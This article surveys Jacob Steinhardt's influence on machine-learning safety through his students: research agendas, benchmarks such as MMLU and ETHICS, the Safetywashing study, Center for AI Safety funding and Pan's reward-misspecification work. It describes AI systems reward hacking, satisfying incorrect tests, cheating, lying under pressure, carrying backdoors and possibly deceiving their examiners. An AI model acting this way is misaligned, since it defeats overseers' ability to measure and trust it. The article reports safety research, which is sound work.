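# Jacob Steinhardt's influence on machine-learning safety through his students

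## Steinhardt's research group and the agendas that defined ML safety

Jacob Steinhardt is a professor of statistics and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and heads Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for inspecting AI systems. His field is machine-learning safety (ML safety), which uses the methods of machine learning to make AI systems reliable, monitorable and aligned with human aims. Several researchers who worked with him as students have become prominent in the field. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that he and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022, and others have gone to AI companies. It is hard to say how much of their work traces back to Steinhardt, but he has helped shape the field by writing about which problems matter, supervising papers, helping to build tests that other people use, and helping to bring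 in money and institutions.

Steinhardt studied at MIT and took his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025). The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists his thesis as *Learning from Untrusted Data*, and several of his papers from those years concern attackers who tamper with a model's training data or inputs. He then did a postdoc at OpenAI. He also worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, and advised it on technical questions. He joined the Berkeley faculty in 2019 and launched Transluce with a co-founder in October 2024.

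The work of Steinhardt and his students involves several technical terms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. Reward hacking means raising that score in ways that do not serve the designers' aim. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, which makes human approval the proxy. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Co-advising means that two professors supervise one doctoral student together. A paper's senior author is the supervising researcher, who is usually listed last in machine learning.

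### Seven researchers and their ties to Steinhardt

| Researcher | Tie to Steinhardt | Co-advisor | Years | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Co-advisee | Dawn Song | Joint papers 2021–2022; doctorate 2022 | Executive director, Center for AI Safety |
| Collin Burns | Student collaborator; advising unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Joint papers 2021–2023 | Formerly OpenAI and Anthropic; no current post confirmed |
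| Alexander Pan | Sole advisee | None | Joint papers 2021–2026; doctorate 2026 | Safety work at xAI |
| Erik Jones | Advisee | None named | Joint papers 2022–2025 | Researcher at Anthropic (April 2025) |
| Ruiqi Zhong | Student collaborator; advising unconfirmed | Possibly Dan Klein | Joint papers 2021–2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Jiahai Feng | Student collaborator; advising unconfirmed | Possibly Stuart Russell | Joint papers 2023–2025 | Unconfirmed |
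| Danny Halawi | Student collaborator; advising unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Joint papers 2024 | Unconfirmed |

The connection to Steinhardt is clearest for Hendrycks, Pan and Jones. Hendrycks's dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), names Steinhardt as committee chair and the Berkeley professor Dawn Song as co-chair. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks* lists his current post. Berkeley's *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026) lists Steinhardt as the only advisor for Pan's *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, and Pan writes on his own page that he works on safety at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship notice, *Erik Jones*, lists Steinhardt as Jones's only advisor, and the Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025) places him at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

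For the other four, the evidence is joint papers. ML Anthology's publication index, *Steinhardt, Jacob*, lists three papers that Zhong wrote with Steinhardt and the Berkeley professor Dan Klein between 2022 and 2024, and two that Feng wrote with Steinhardt and Stuart Russell, also of Berkeley, in 2025. That pattern often means co-advising but doesn't prove it. Burns names no advisor on his page. His most recent appointment, as director of the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models, fell through. The department chose the science administrator Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Halawi's three papers with Steinhardt all date from 2024, and Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists work by Halawi among the outputs of a project it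 supported under Steinhardt's name.

Steinhardt is last author, the senior author's place, on all the papers that ML Anthology lists him as having written with Pan, Jones, Feng or Halawi. On his papers with Hendrycks, the last author is sometimes Steinhardt, sometimes Song, and on two papers from 2022 Hendrycks himself. Even a student with only one advisor can have more than one mentor. Of the seven papers on Pan's page, three have Steinhardt as last author, and another three have Hendrycks as last author and don't include Steinhardt. By that measure, Hendrycks had as large a part in Pan's published work as Steinhardt did.

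The seven are also only some of Steinhardt's students. Two others, Alexander Wei and Meena Jagadeesan, each wrote at least four papers with him. Several of those papers are on the economics of recommender systems and matching markets, which is only loosely connected to safety.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016)

Steinhardt made his best-known contribution to the field's agenda before he had any students, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) while at Stanford. *Concrete Problems* sets out five research problems about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of machine-learning systems. Public discussion of such accidents had mostly focused on superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. The six co-authors thought these scenarios were unnecessary for discussing accidents and could lead to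 speculation that "lack[s] precision". They preferred problems that researchers could experiment on immediately with existing systems.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts five problems by where in the design process the fault arises, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate each. If the designers choose the wrong objective, the robot may cause *negative side effects*, such as breaking things that its reward leaves out, or engage in *reward hacking*, for instance by switching off its own camera so that it sees no mess. The designers may instead know the right objective but find it impractical to evaluate often, which creates the problem of *scalable oversight*. For example, the robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray phones, and it cannot ask the office staff about every object. Finally, learning may go wrong even with the right objective. *Safe exploration*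 means trying new mopping strategies without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Robustness to distributional shift* means coping with conditions that differ from those in training, as when a robot trained in an office starts work on a factory floor.

The paper's discussion of side effects shows how it turns a worry into a research question. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. Going around the vase takes longer, so the robot does best by knocking it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot might damage.

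A more general remedy is to penalise change itself by subtracting from the robot's reward a multiple of *d(sᵢ, s₀)*, the distance between the room's present state *sᵢ* and its initial state *s₀*. This protects the vase, but it also gives the robot a reason to stop anyone else from changing the room, because a person who moves a chair increases *d* just as a broken vase does.

Amodei and colleagues therefore compare the future that follows from the robot's actual behaviour with the future that would follow if it acted passively, under a policy called *π_null*. The moved chair appears in both futures, so the comparison isolates the change that the robot caused. This version also has a flaw, because suddenly doing nothing is not passive if the robot is carrying something heavy. Replacing *π_null* with a policy that is clumsy but known to be safe might help. Even then, much depends on how the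 designer represents the room, since a spinning fan can count as either constant or constantly changing, depending on the measure of distance.

Another proposal is to penalise the robot's capacity for influence as well as its actual effects. One existing measure of this capacity, empowerment, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and its possible future states, or roughly how many distinguishable outcomes it can bring about. But empowerment can understate impact, because a button that cuts the power to a million homes offers only two choices and so counts as a single bit. Penalising empowerment could also lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

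None of these proposals solves the problem, and the co-authors present them as preliminary. They are still close to ideal for a doctoral student, because each has a definition and a known way of failing, which suggests the next experiment. Other researchers did take up the problem. AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments, includes a task in which the agent must reach its destination without leaving the world in an irreversible state. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes this task in a passage that calls the 2016 paper a landmark. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) cites several papers on the problem, including work on penalties based on which states an agent can still reach.

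Steinhardt was the third of six authors on this founding agenda, though the biography in LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* says he "wrote" the paper. The first two authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, were both then at Google and are marked as equal contributors.

### "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021)

Steinhardt moved to last author on the next agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), and his doctoral student Hendrycks was first author. Their co-authors were Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI, who had also co-written the 2016 paper. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* defines ML safety as machine-learning research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but extreme events, and divides it into four areas.

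*Robustness* is the capacity to withstand hazards, including freak events and deliberate attacks. In much of the existing work on attacks, the adversary can change an image only very slightly, within a fixed mathematical limit. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that real attackers aren't bound by such limits. For example, a malicious program needn't resemble a harmless one to get past a detector. They ask for research on attacks that people can plainly see, or whose form the defender doesn't know beforehand.

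*Monitoring* means identifying hazards while a model is in use. It includes anomaly detection, calibration and finding hidden functions, or backdoors. The paper reports that anomaly detectors for large-scale images could not reliably flag random noise as unusual. When a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time, which helps a human supervisor decide when to overrule the model. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might work properly at a building's entrance until someone arrives wearing a particular piece of jewellery, then open the door.

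*Alignment* is the task of building models that represent and safely pursue human values, which are hard to specify. *Systemic safety* concerns the context in which people handle AI systems, and includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks.

The first paper sorted problems by the origin of the fault, whereas the second sorts them by the kind of defence. Malicious people hardly figure in the first, which is about accidents, but they appear in at least three of the second's four areas. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contains a similar comparison, with monitoring and systemic effects as the main additions. The older problems became parts of a larger programme. Distributional shift fits under robustness, and reward hacking and side effects fit most naturally under alignment. The programme's sense of urgency came from recent large-scale models and from engineering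 disasters such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

Researchers also gained a more standard way to turn a safety concern into a paper. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested experiments for each problem. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) discusses robustness and monitoring in a fixed format, giving a motivation and then a list of research directions. For rare events, the first direction is to build new benchmarks and test environments. A student who builds a good test can publish it whether or not anyone can pass it. This makes the field considerably easier to enter, but it also steers research towards whatever a test can measure.

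The paper's agenda most likely came from both Steinhardt and his student Hendrycks, rather than from Steinhardt alone, since they had overlapping interests and had both already begun the work it describes. The paper became a chapter of Hendrycks's dissertation, which Steinhardt chaired, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, Steinhardt counts it among the "position papers on research agendas" that he has written. But Hendrycks says he and Kevin Gimpel proposed a test and a baseline method for anomaly detection in 2016, three years before Steinhardt arrived at Berkeley. Steinhardt had already written a thesis on untrustworthy data when he arrived.

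### Choosing what to work on first

Steinhardt has also written about how to do research in general. In his essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, he describes how he used to do the easy parts of a project first. He would then find a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to throw the earlier work away. He recommends ordering the steps by how much information each yields per unit of time, so that a doomed project fails early.

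Suppose a project has two steps, both of which must succeed. Step A takes 1 day and fails 40% of the time; step B takes 5 days and fails 50% of the time. A researcher who does A first has a 60% chance of going on to B, so the expected time is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 days. Doing B first takes an expected 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 days. A should come first, even though B is more likely to fail, because the researcher finds out much sooner whether A works.

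The number of possible orders grows rapidly with the number of steps, so Steinhardt offers a shortcut. If failure is equally likely to come to light at any moment during a step, then a step with success probability *p* and duration *T* has a failure rate of ln(1/*p*)/*T*, and the researcher starts with the step that has the highest rate. The rate is about 0.51 per day for A and 0.14 for B. The two methods can disagree in close cases, since the first assumes that failure shows only at the end of a step, and Steinhardt warns that real estimates are never this precise. He thinks researchers gain more from "de-risking", which means looking for a quick test of whether each part can work at all before building anything. With a large dataset, for example, a researcher might download a few thousand examples and read some of them before processing the rest.

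Steinhardt reports going from little progress in over a year to finishing a project every four months, though he acknowledges that other changes contributed. His account covers only his own productivity and doesn't establish how his students worked. It fits well with the two agendas, which favour problems that an experiment can answer soon.

A serious objection to the same preference is that a researcher who ranks problems by information per unit of time will put last any failure that will appear only in a far more capable system, however grave it is. Such a failure yields no information until somebody builds that system, whereas failures in present models yield it within weeks. The 2016 paper's impatient treatment of extreme scenarios also favors work on present failures.

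Steinhardt concedes a good deal of this in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of essays from 2022. The title comes from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that changes in quantity can produce new kinds of behaviour. Steinhardt applies the idea to AI in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), where he argues that larger models will differ in kind from present ones. For instance, a little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed tightly produces a nuclear reaction. He infers that some important failures will not appear in any existing system and may arrive too quickly for researchers to wait and see. He therefore thinks thought experiments deserve a place beside evidence from current models and comparisons with humans, a clear change in tone from 2016.

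Steinhardt disagrees with the more philosophical camp about what experiments can show. He argues that well-chosen findings generalize surprisingly far, even across abrupt changes in what models can do. His strongest evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and both the problem and its main partial remedy, training on such examples, persisted through large changes in how people build and train models. He also cites biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria and learned things that held for far more complex organisms.

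One reader of the series replied that those biologists already knew a good deal about the complex organisms they hoped to explain, whereas nobody has yet examined future AI systems. More seriously, Steinhardt himself concedes that an AI much cleverer than its examiners, and intent on deceiving them, could corrupt their measurements. He thinks experiments would come too late to help by then, so the task is to steer training away from producing such a system. His defence of working on present models therefore depends on some sign of the dangerous tendencies appearing in models still too weak to hide them.

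## Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety and Open Philanthropy funding

Dan Hendrycks led work on three benchmarks while Steinhardt and Dawn Song advised him at Berkeley. MMLU tests knowledge, MATH tests mathematical problem-solving, and ETHICS, the only one plainly about safety, tests whether a model can predict ordinary moral judgements. Collin Burns was second author on all three, and Song and Steinhardt were the last two authors.

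### MMLU, MATH and ETHICS

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources such as practice exams. Each prompt contains up to five solved examples from one subject, followed by a new question from the same subject with four options, A to D. The letter the model rates as most probable counts as its answer, and the score is the percentage of questions it gets right.

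One sample question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100, with 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the choices. The answer is 76 because the list includes both ends, but a model that only subtracts 25 from 100 will choose 75. Guessing at random among the four choices scores 25% on average.

Random guessing would score about 25% on the 14,079 questions in the test set, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 14,079), or about 0.4 percentage points. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 43.9%, which is roughly what a model would get by reliably answering a quarter of the questions and guessing on the rest (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.44). The smaller versions scored about 25%. UnifiedQA, which other researchers had trained on question-answering, did best at 48.9%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and his co-authors estimated expert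 performance at about 90%.

GPT-3's knowledge was very uneven. It scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry. Guessing on a subject with only 100 questions has a standard deviation of over 4 points, so 26% is no evidence of any knowledge of chemistry.

The MATH benchmark tests more than recall or routine calculation. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with 5,000 set aside for testing. In one problem, the model must work out how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. Two yellows make one pair and two different colours make six, so the answer is 7. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and treats equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as the same.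 The model gets no credit for good working, and guessing rarely succeeds because the problems aren't multiple choice.

When MATH was released, models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on it. A few university students tried 20 of the problems by hand in an hour. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Extrapolating from existing models, the co-authors estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to reach 40%, whereas the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion. They concluded that progress would need new algorithms as well as bigger models. Progress came much sooner than their estimate suggested, partly because developers learned to train models to reason in steps. In 2021, having models write out their steps before answering had lowered their scores.

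*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of over 130,000 scenarios about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the scenarios. The researchers discarded those on which other workers disagreed, so the dataset contains no real moral dilemmas. A typical question is whether a teacher's duties include giving students feedback (yes) or cooking them dinner (no).

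ETHICS is scored differently by area. In commonsense morality, a model classifies an act as clearly wrong or not, and in well-being, it ranks two scenarios by pleasantness, so guessing scores 50% in both. In the other areas, it gets credit only for answering a whole group of related items correctly. With four yes-or-no items in a group, guessing scores (½)⁴, or about 6%.

When ETHICS was released, the best model averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on a harder version, from which the researchers had removed items with giveaway cues. One model trained to rate well-being made bizarre errors, rating winning $100,000 as better than winning $101,000 and the death of everyone on Earth as better than a severe car accident.

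Leading models now score above 90% on both MMLU and MATH, so neither test helps much in ranking them. Developers rarely report ETHICS scores for new models, and there is no comparable current figure.

### Credit for MMLU

LawZero's biography says Steinhardt "designed MMLU", which is more than the paper supports. The paper has seven authors, with Hendrycks first and Steinhardt last. The first author has usually done most of the work, and the test and its code are in Hendrycks's own online repository. Song was also a senior author.

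Hendrycks therefore has the best claim to be called the designer of MMLU. Steinhardt may well have shaped it in ways that an author list can't show, but the evidence supports at most calling him a co-designer. Much the same is true of MATH and ETHICS, although Burns has a larger claim on ETHICS because a note credits him and Hendrycks with equal contributions.

### Whether such benchmarks help safety

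The same biography describes MMLU as a measure of what AI systems can do. One objection to such work is that developers compete on popular benchmarks, so safety researchers who build one that measures general ability may be speeding up development of the systems that worry them.

The objection applies most strongly to MATH, which contributed directly to capability because it came with training material as well as a test. Hendrycks and his co-authors released worked solutions and a 23-gigabyte collection of practice problems. Training on this collection let a model with 100 million parameters do about as well as one 130 times its size.

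MMLU had more of a safety rationale. Its co-authors found that models were especially weak on law and morality, and argued that a system aligned with human values would need to do well on both. This is fair, but a system can know the law without obeying it. Nobody knows how much either benchmark accelerated progress, but developers had strong commercial reasons to want models that know facts and can do mathematics, and would surely have found other ways to measure both.

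Hendrycks later took up a version of the objection. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks supplied the idea for the study. He and Alexander Pan were co-authors, but Steinhardt was not.

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, including MMLU and MATH, and put all the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation, and each model's position along it became its "capabilities score". They ranked the models by that score and by their results on each safety benchmark, with a higher result always meaning safer, and calculated the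 correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Predicting moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
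| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attack text | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS tracks general ability more closely than capability tests typically track one another. This is probably because ETHICS tests knowledge of what people consider wrong, which a better-informed model will have, whereas MACHIAVELLI (a later benchmark from Pan, Hendrycks and others) measures what a model does. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study had the same problem as ETHICS.

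ImageNet-A, another test Hendrycks and Steinhardt had worked on, fared even worse. It consists of ordinary photographs that image classifiers get wrong, and results on it correlated at 97.9% with plain accuracy. To its credit, *Safetywashing* reports some of its most damaging results about its own co-authors' earlier work. WMDP, also from the Center for AI Safety, comes out well, however.

A safety property can be important even when the correlation is high. Ren and colleagues argue that if a property improves anyway as models grow, researchers should focus on problems that will remain. This advice is sensible if the trend continues, but a correlation across 26 models from one period can't guarantee that. They also acknowledge that some older robustness tests may have measured something distinct in earlier models.

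A benchmark like ETHICS also has a narrower use, comparing one model before and after a safety treatment, while its general ability stays roughly fixed. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to this use once a benchmark becomes popular, because building a more capable model is an easier way to raise the score.

People usually defend benchmarks by arguing that nobody can manage progress without measuring it. Ren and colleagues partly agree, saying that benchmarks give diagnostic information that can guide policy. Their study also depended on MMLU and MATH, because they needed good tests of capability to separate it from safety. The argument is a reasonably good defence of MMLU as a gauge that regulators and outside researchers can use, but it doesn't show that MMLU made any model safer.

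### The Center for AI Safety

The Center was founded in 2022 and has a policy on the problem that *Safetywashing* describes. According to its *CAIS AI Safety Research*, the Center does not pursue work that makes a model safer by improving its general capabilities. The Center's list of safety papers includes ETHICS but not MMLU or MATH.

Much of the Center's early research concerned misuse. HarmBench (2024) is a standard set of tests for whether attackers can get a model to comply with harmful requests. WMDP (2024) has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, which researchers can use to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. The Center's *AISN #45* (2024) prominently features "circuit breakers", a method that interrupts a model as it starts to produce dangerous output.

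The Center also set out to bring more people into the field. It runs a computing cluster for safety researchers, created an online course called Intro to ML Safety and paid philosophers to work on conceptual questions. Hendrycks published a textbook in 2024 and a Coursera course in 2026. The Center's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

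The Center for AI Safety is probably best known for its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. The statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported that it had over 300 signatories that day, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The statement proposes no policy, which helps explain how so many people with different views could sign it.

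The Center's work broadened in 2025 and 2026. The MASK benchmark (2025) follows directly from the complaint about safetywashing, because it separates honesty from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt treated advanced AI as a problem of deterrence between states. A 2026 paper measures the "functional wellbeing" of AI systems. CheatBench, from September 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat when honest work is hard.

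The Center has also kept building tests of general ability, such as Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, both from 2025, which it labels "capability benchmarks". Its policy evidently allows measuring capabilities but not improving them for the sake of safety. The concern that MMLU sped up AI development also applies to these newer tests.

Steinhardt's documented involvement with the Center for AI Safety is small. He signed the extinction statement as an assistant professor at Berkeley, along with several hundred other academics and public figures. The Center lists ten papers that he wrote with Hendrycks, including *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Most predate the Center, and only three date from 2022 or later, the last from October 2023. Signing the statement, co-writing these papers and having advised the Center's director do not amount to a role in founding or running it.

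### Grants and fellowships

Open Philanthropy funded much of the work of both Steinhardt's group and the Center. Many of its grants went through Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy also supported Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell leads.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
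| August 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 | Launch, over five years |
| December 2019 | Steinhardt's group | $1,111,000 | Research by students, over three years |
| November 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and prizes |
| April 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $1,866,559 | Exit grant |
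| May 2025 | Steinhardt's group | $2,587,634 | Computing, over three years |
| Date not given | Steinhardt's group | $100,000 | Running costs |
| Date not given | CHAI | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years |

Steinhardt received the first grant in the year he joined Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* describes it as money for students to work on robustness, value learning and ways of combining people's preferences. Open Philanthropy later added the small sum for running the lab. The largest of the three grants pays for computing time for Steinhardt, his students and other Berkeley researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. That notice also mentions support in March 2022 but gives no amount, so the total of about $3.8 million may be incomplete.

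The Center for AI Safety received over three times as much, about $12.5 million, in less than a year. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records the first grant. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* records a smaller one for the philosophy fellowship and for competitions at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The next grant appears in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, which cites the Center's advocacy as well as its research. The last was meant to cover about a year of operations, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, which gives no reason for ending the support.

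CHAI's two grants come to about $17.5 million, more than four times the known total for Steinhardt's group. The comparison somewhat favours CHAI, because it is a centre with several professors. Open Philanthropy argued when explaining the first grant that an academic centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it. It said the renewal was partly for training more students. Berkeley had a well-funded safety centre three years before Steinhardt arrived, so he was not solely responsible for making the university a hub for the subject.

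Steinhardt was thus a grantee of an organisation he had also advised. Open Philanthropy has said little publicly about how it handled this. For the 2019 grant, it names Daniel Dewey as the investigator and says that Berkeley staff reviewed the notice before publication. It doesn't mention Steinhardt's advisory work, when that work ended or whether he stepped aside from any decision. The omission isn't evidence of anything improper, but outsiders can't judge whether the overlap was handled well.

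Steinhardt's part in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for alignment proposals is also unclear. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records $14,459,002 in awards from April 2022. It lists Dan Klein, who wrote papers with Steinhardt and Ruiqi Zhong, as a recipient, but does not name Steinhardt as either a recipient or an author of the call.

Some money went directly to students. Hendrycks held fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation, and Erik Jones held one from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Schmidt Sciences, Eric Schmidt's research charity, supported a project under Steinhardt's name. The MMLU paper acknowledges Hendrycks's two fellowships and a separate National Science Foundation award, but not the grant Steinhardt had received nine months earlier. The ETHICS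 paper acknowledges the same funding, along with the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for the dataset. Hendrycks therefore had some funding of his own for the benchmarks that made him well known.

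## Students' work on faulty rewards and on finding model failures

Reward hacking was one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Alexander Pan studied it in his early work with Steinhardt. Erik Jones and Ruiqi Zhong worked on the related problem of finding a language model's failures when its supervisors can read only a tiny fraction of what it writes.

### Reward misspecification

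By 2022 researchers had many anecdotes about reward hacking but little systematic evidence of when it happens. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied it in four simulated environments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. For each environment they wrote a true reward, which represents what the designers want, and at least one flawed proxy. They trained agents on a proxy alone and scored them on both rewards.

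| Environment | What the agent controls | Proxies tested | Cases where true reward fell | Abrupt falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Acceleration of some of the cars | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | Severity of social-distancing rules | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | A plane flying over a river | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | A diabetic patient's insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The nine proxies contain three kinds of mistake. Some include the right considerations but give them the wrong weights, for example by penalising acceleration too little. Others use a different measure of the same thing, such as average speed instead of average journey time. One measures traffic only near a junction.

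Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As a check, they also tried longer training, finer control and better information, such as more infection testing in the COVID-19 simulation.

The clearest case is a highway that cars join from a ramp. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy is average speed. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and the agent controls one on the ramp. If that car merges, all eleven slow to 20 metres per second and cover a kilometre in 50 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other ten keep going at 25 metres per second and cover the kilometre in 40 seconds, so the average speed of all eleven rises to 250/11, or about 22.7 metres per second. But if the stopped car takes ten minutes, the average journey time also rises, from 50 seconds to (10 × 40 + 600)/11, or about 91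 seconds.

In the experiment, agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size parked on the ramp instead. The proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped sharply, a change that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Someone who extrapolated from the smaller agents would have had no warning. Steinhardt makes the same argument in *More Is Different for AI*, and the paper cites the Anderson essay from which he took that title.

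The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even where hacking occurred. Designers therefore can't show that a proxy is safe by checking that it usually agrees with what they want, because a capable agent may find the unusual situations where it doesn't. But greater capability doesn't always do harm. In one version of Riverraid, larger agents flew better and did well on both rewards.

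Some of the five failures are more convincing than others, because the researchers decided which reward counted as the true one. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger agents imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This is a failure only because the true reward also counts the political damage from acting before the public sees much illness. In the glucose simulation, the larger agents reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, and the true reward measures the cost of treatment. Many doctors would prefer the proxy reward here. The traffic results don't depend on such a judgement.

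These agents were also small networks trained for a single task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models, using environments adapted from AI Safety Gridworlds. Training the models directly on the visible reward reliably raised that reward, but their performance on the hidden safety measure did not improve and sometimes got worse.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents automatically. They gave a detector one trusted agent of moderate ability and had it flag agents whose choices differed too much from the trusted agent's. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic bottleneck task but 45.2% on a COVID-19 task, and every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one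 task.

### In-context reward hacking and MACHIAVELLI

The agents in those experiments learned to hack their rewards during training. Pan's later work shows that something similar can happen after training, when the model's parameters are fixed. His dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), calls this in-context reward hacking. It arises from a feedback loop in which a model's outputs change the world, and those changes become part of what the model reads next.

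Suppose a company has a language model write its social-media posts, and each new prompt includes the earlier posts and the number of replies to each. An angry post gets the most replies, so the model makes the next one slightly angrier, and that one gets even more. After many rounds the posts may be very unpleasant, although nobody asked for this or retrained the model. The reply count is the proxy, and the feedback loop optimizes it, as training did in the highway example. A developer who tests the model only on single prompts would miss the problem, since the first post may be acceptable.

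The weakness persists in newer models. *COBALT* (2026) tests a narrower version, in which a model revises a program after seeing which tests it fails, but some tests are incorrect. Even the latest models often changed a program to satisfy the incorrect tests. Training on deliberately corrupted examples reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

Pan and Hendrycks's MACHIAVELLI benchmark consists of text adventures by professional writers, in which a player reads a scene and picks an action. Labels on the scenes record whether the action harms someone or breaks a moral rule, with thirteen categories of violation such as deception, stealing and betrayal. The labels also record power, and *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes the power score as the sum of the agent's gains in physical energy, money, social influence and influence on other characters' well-being, averaged over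 several playthroughs.

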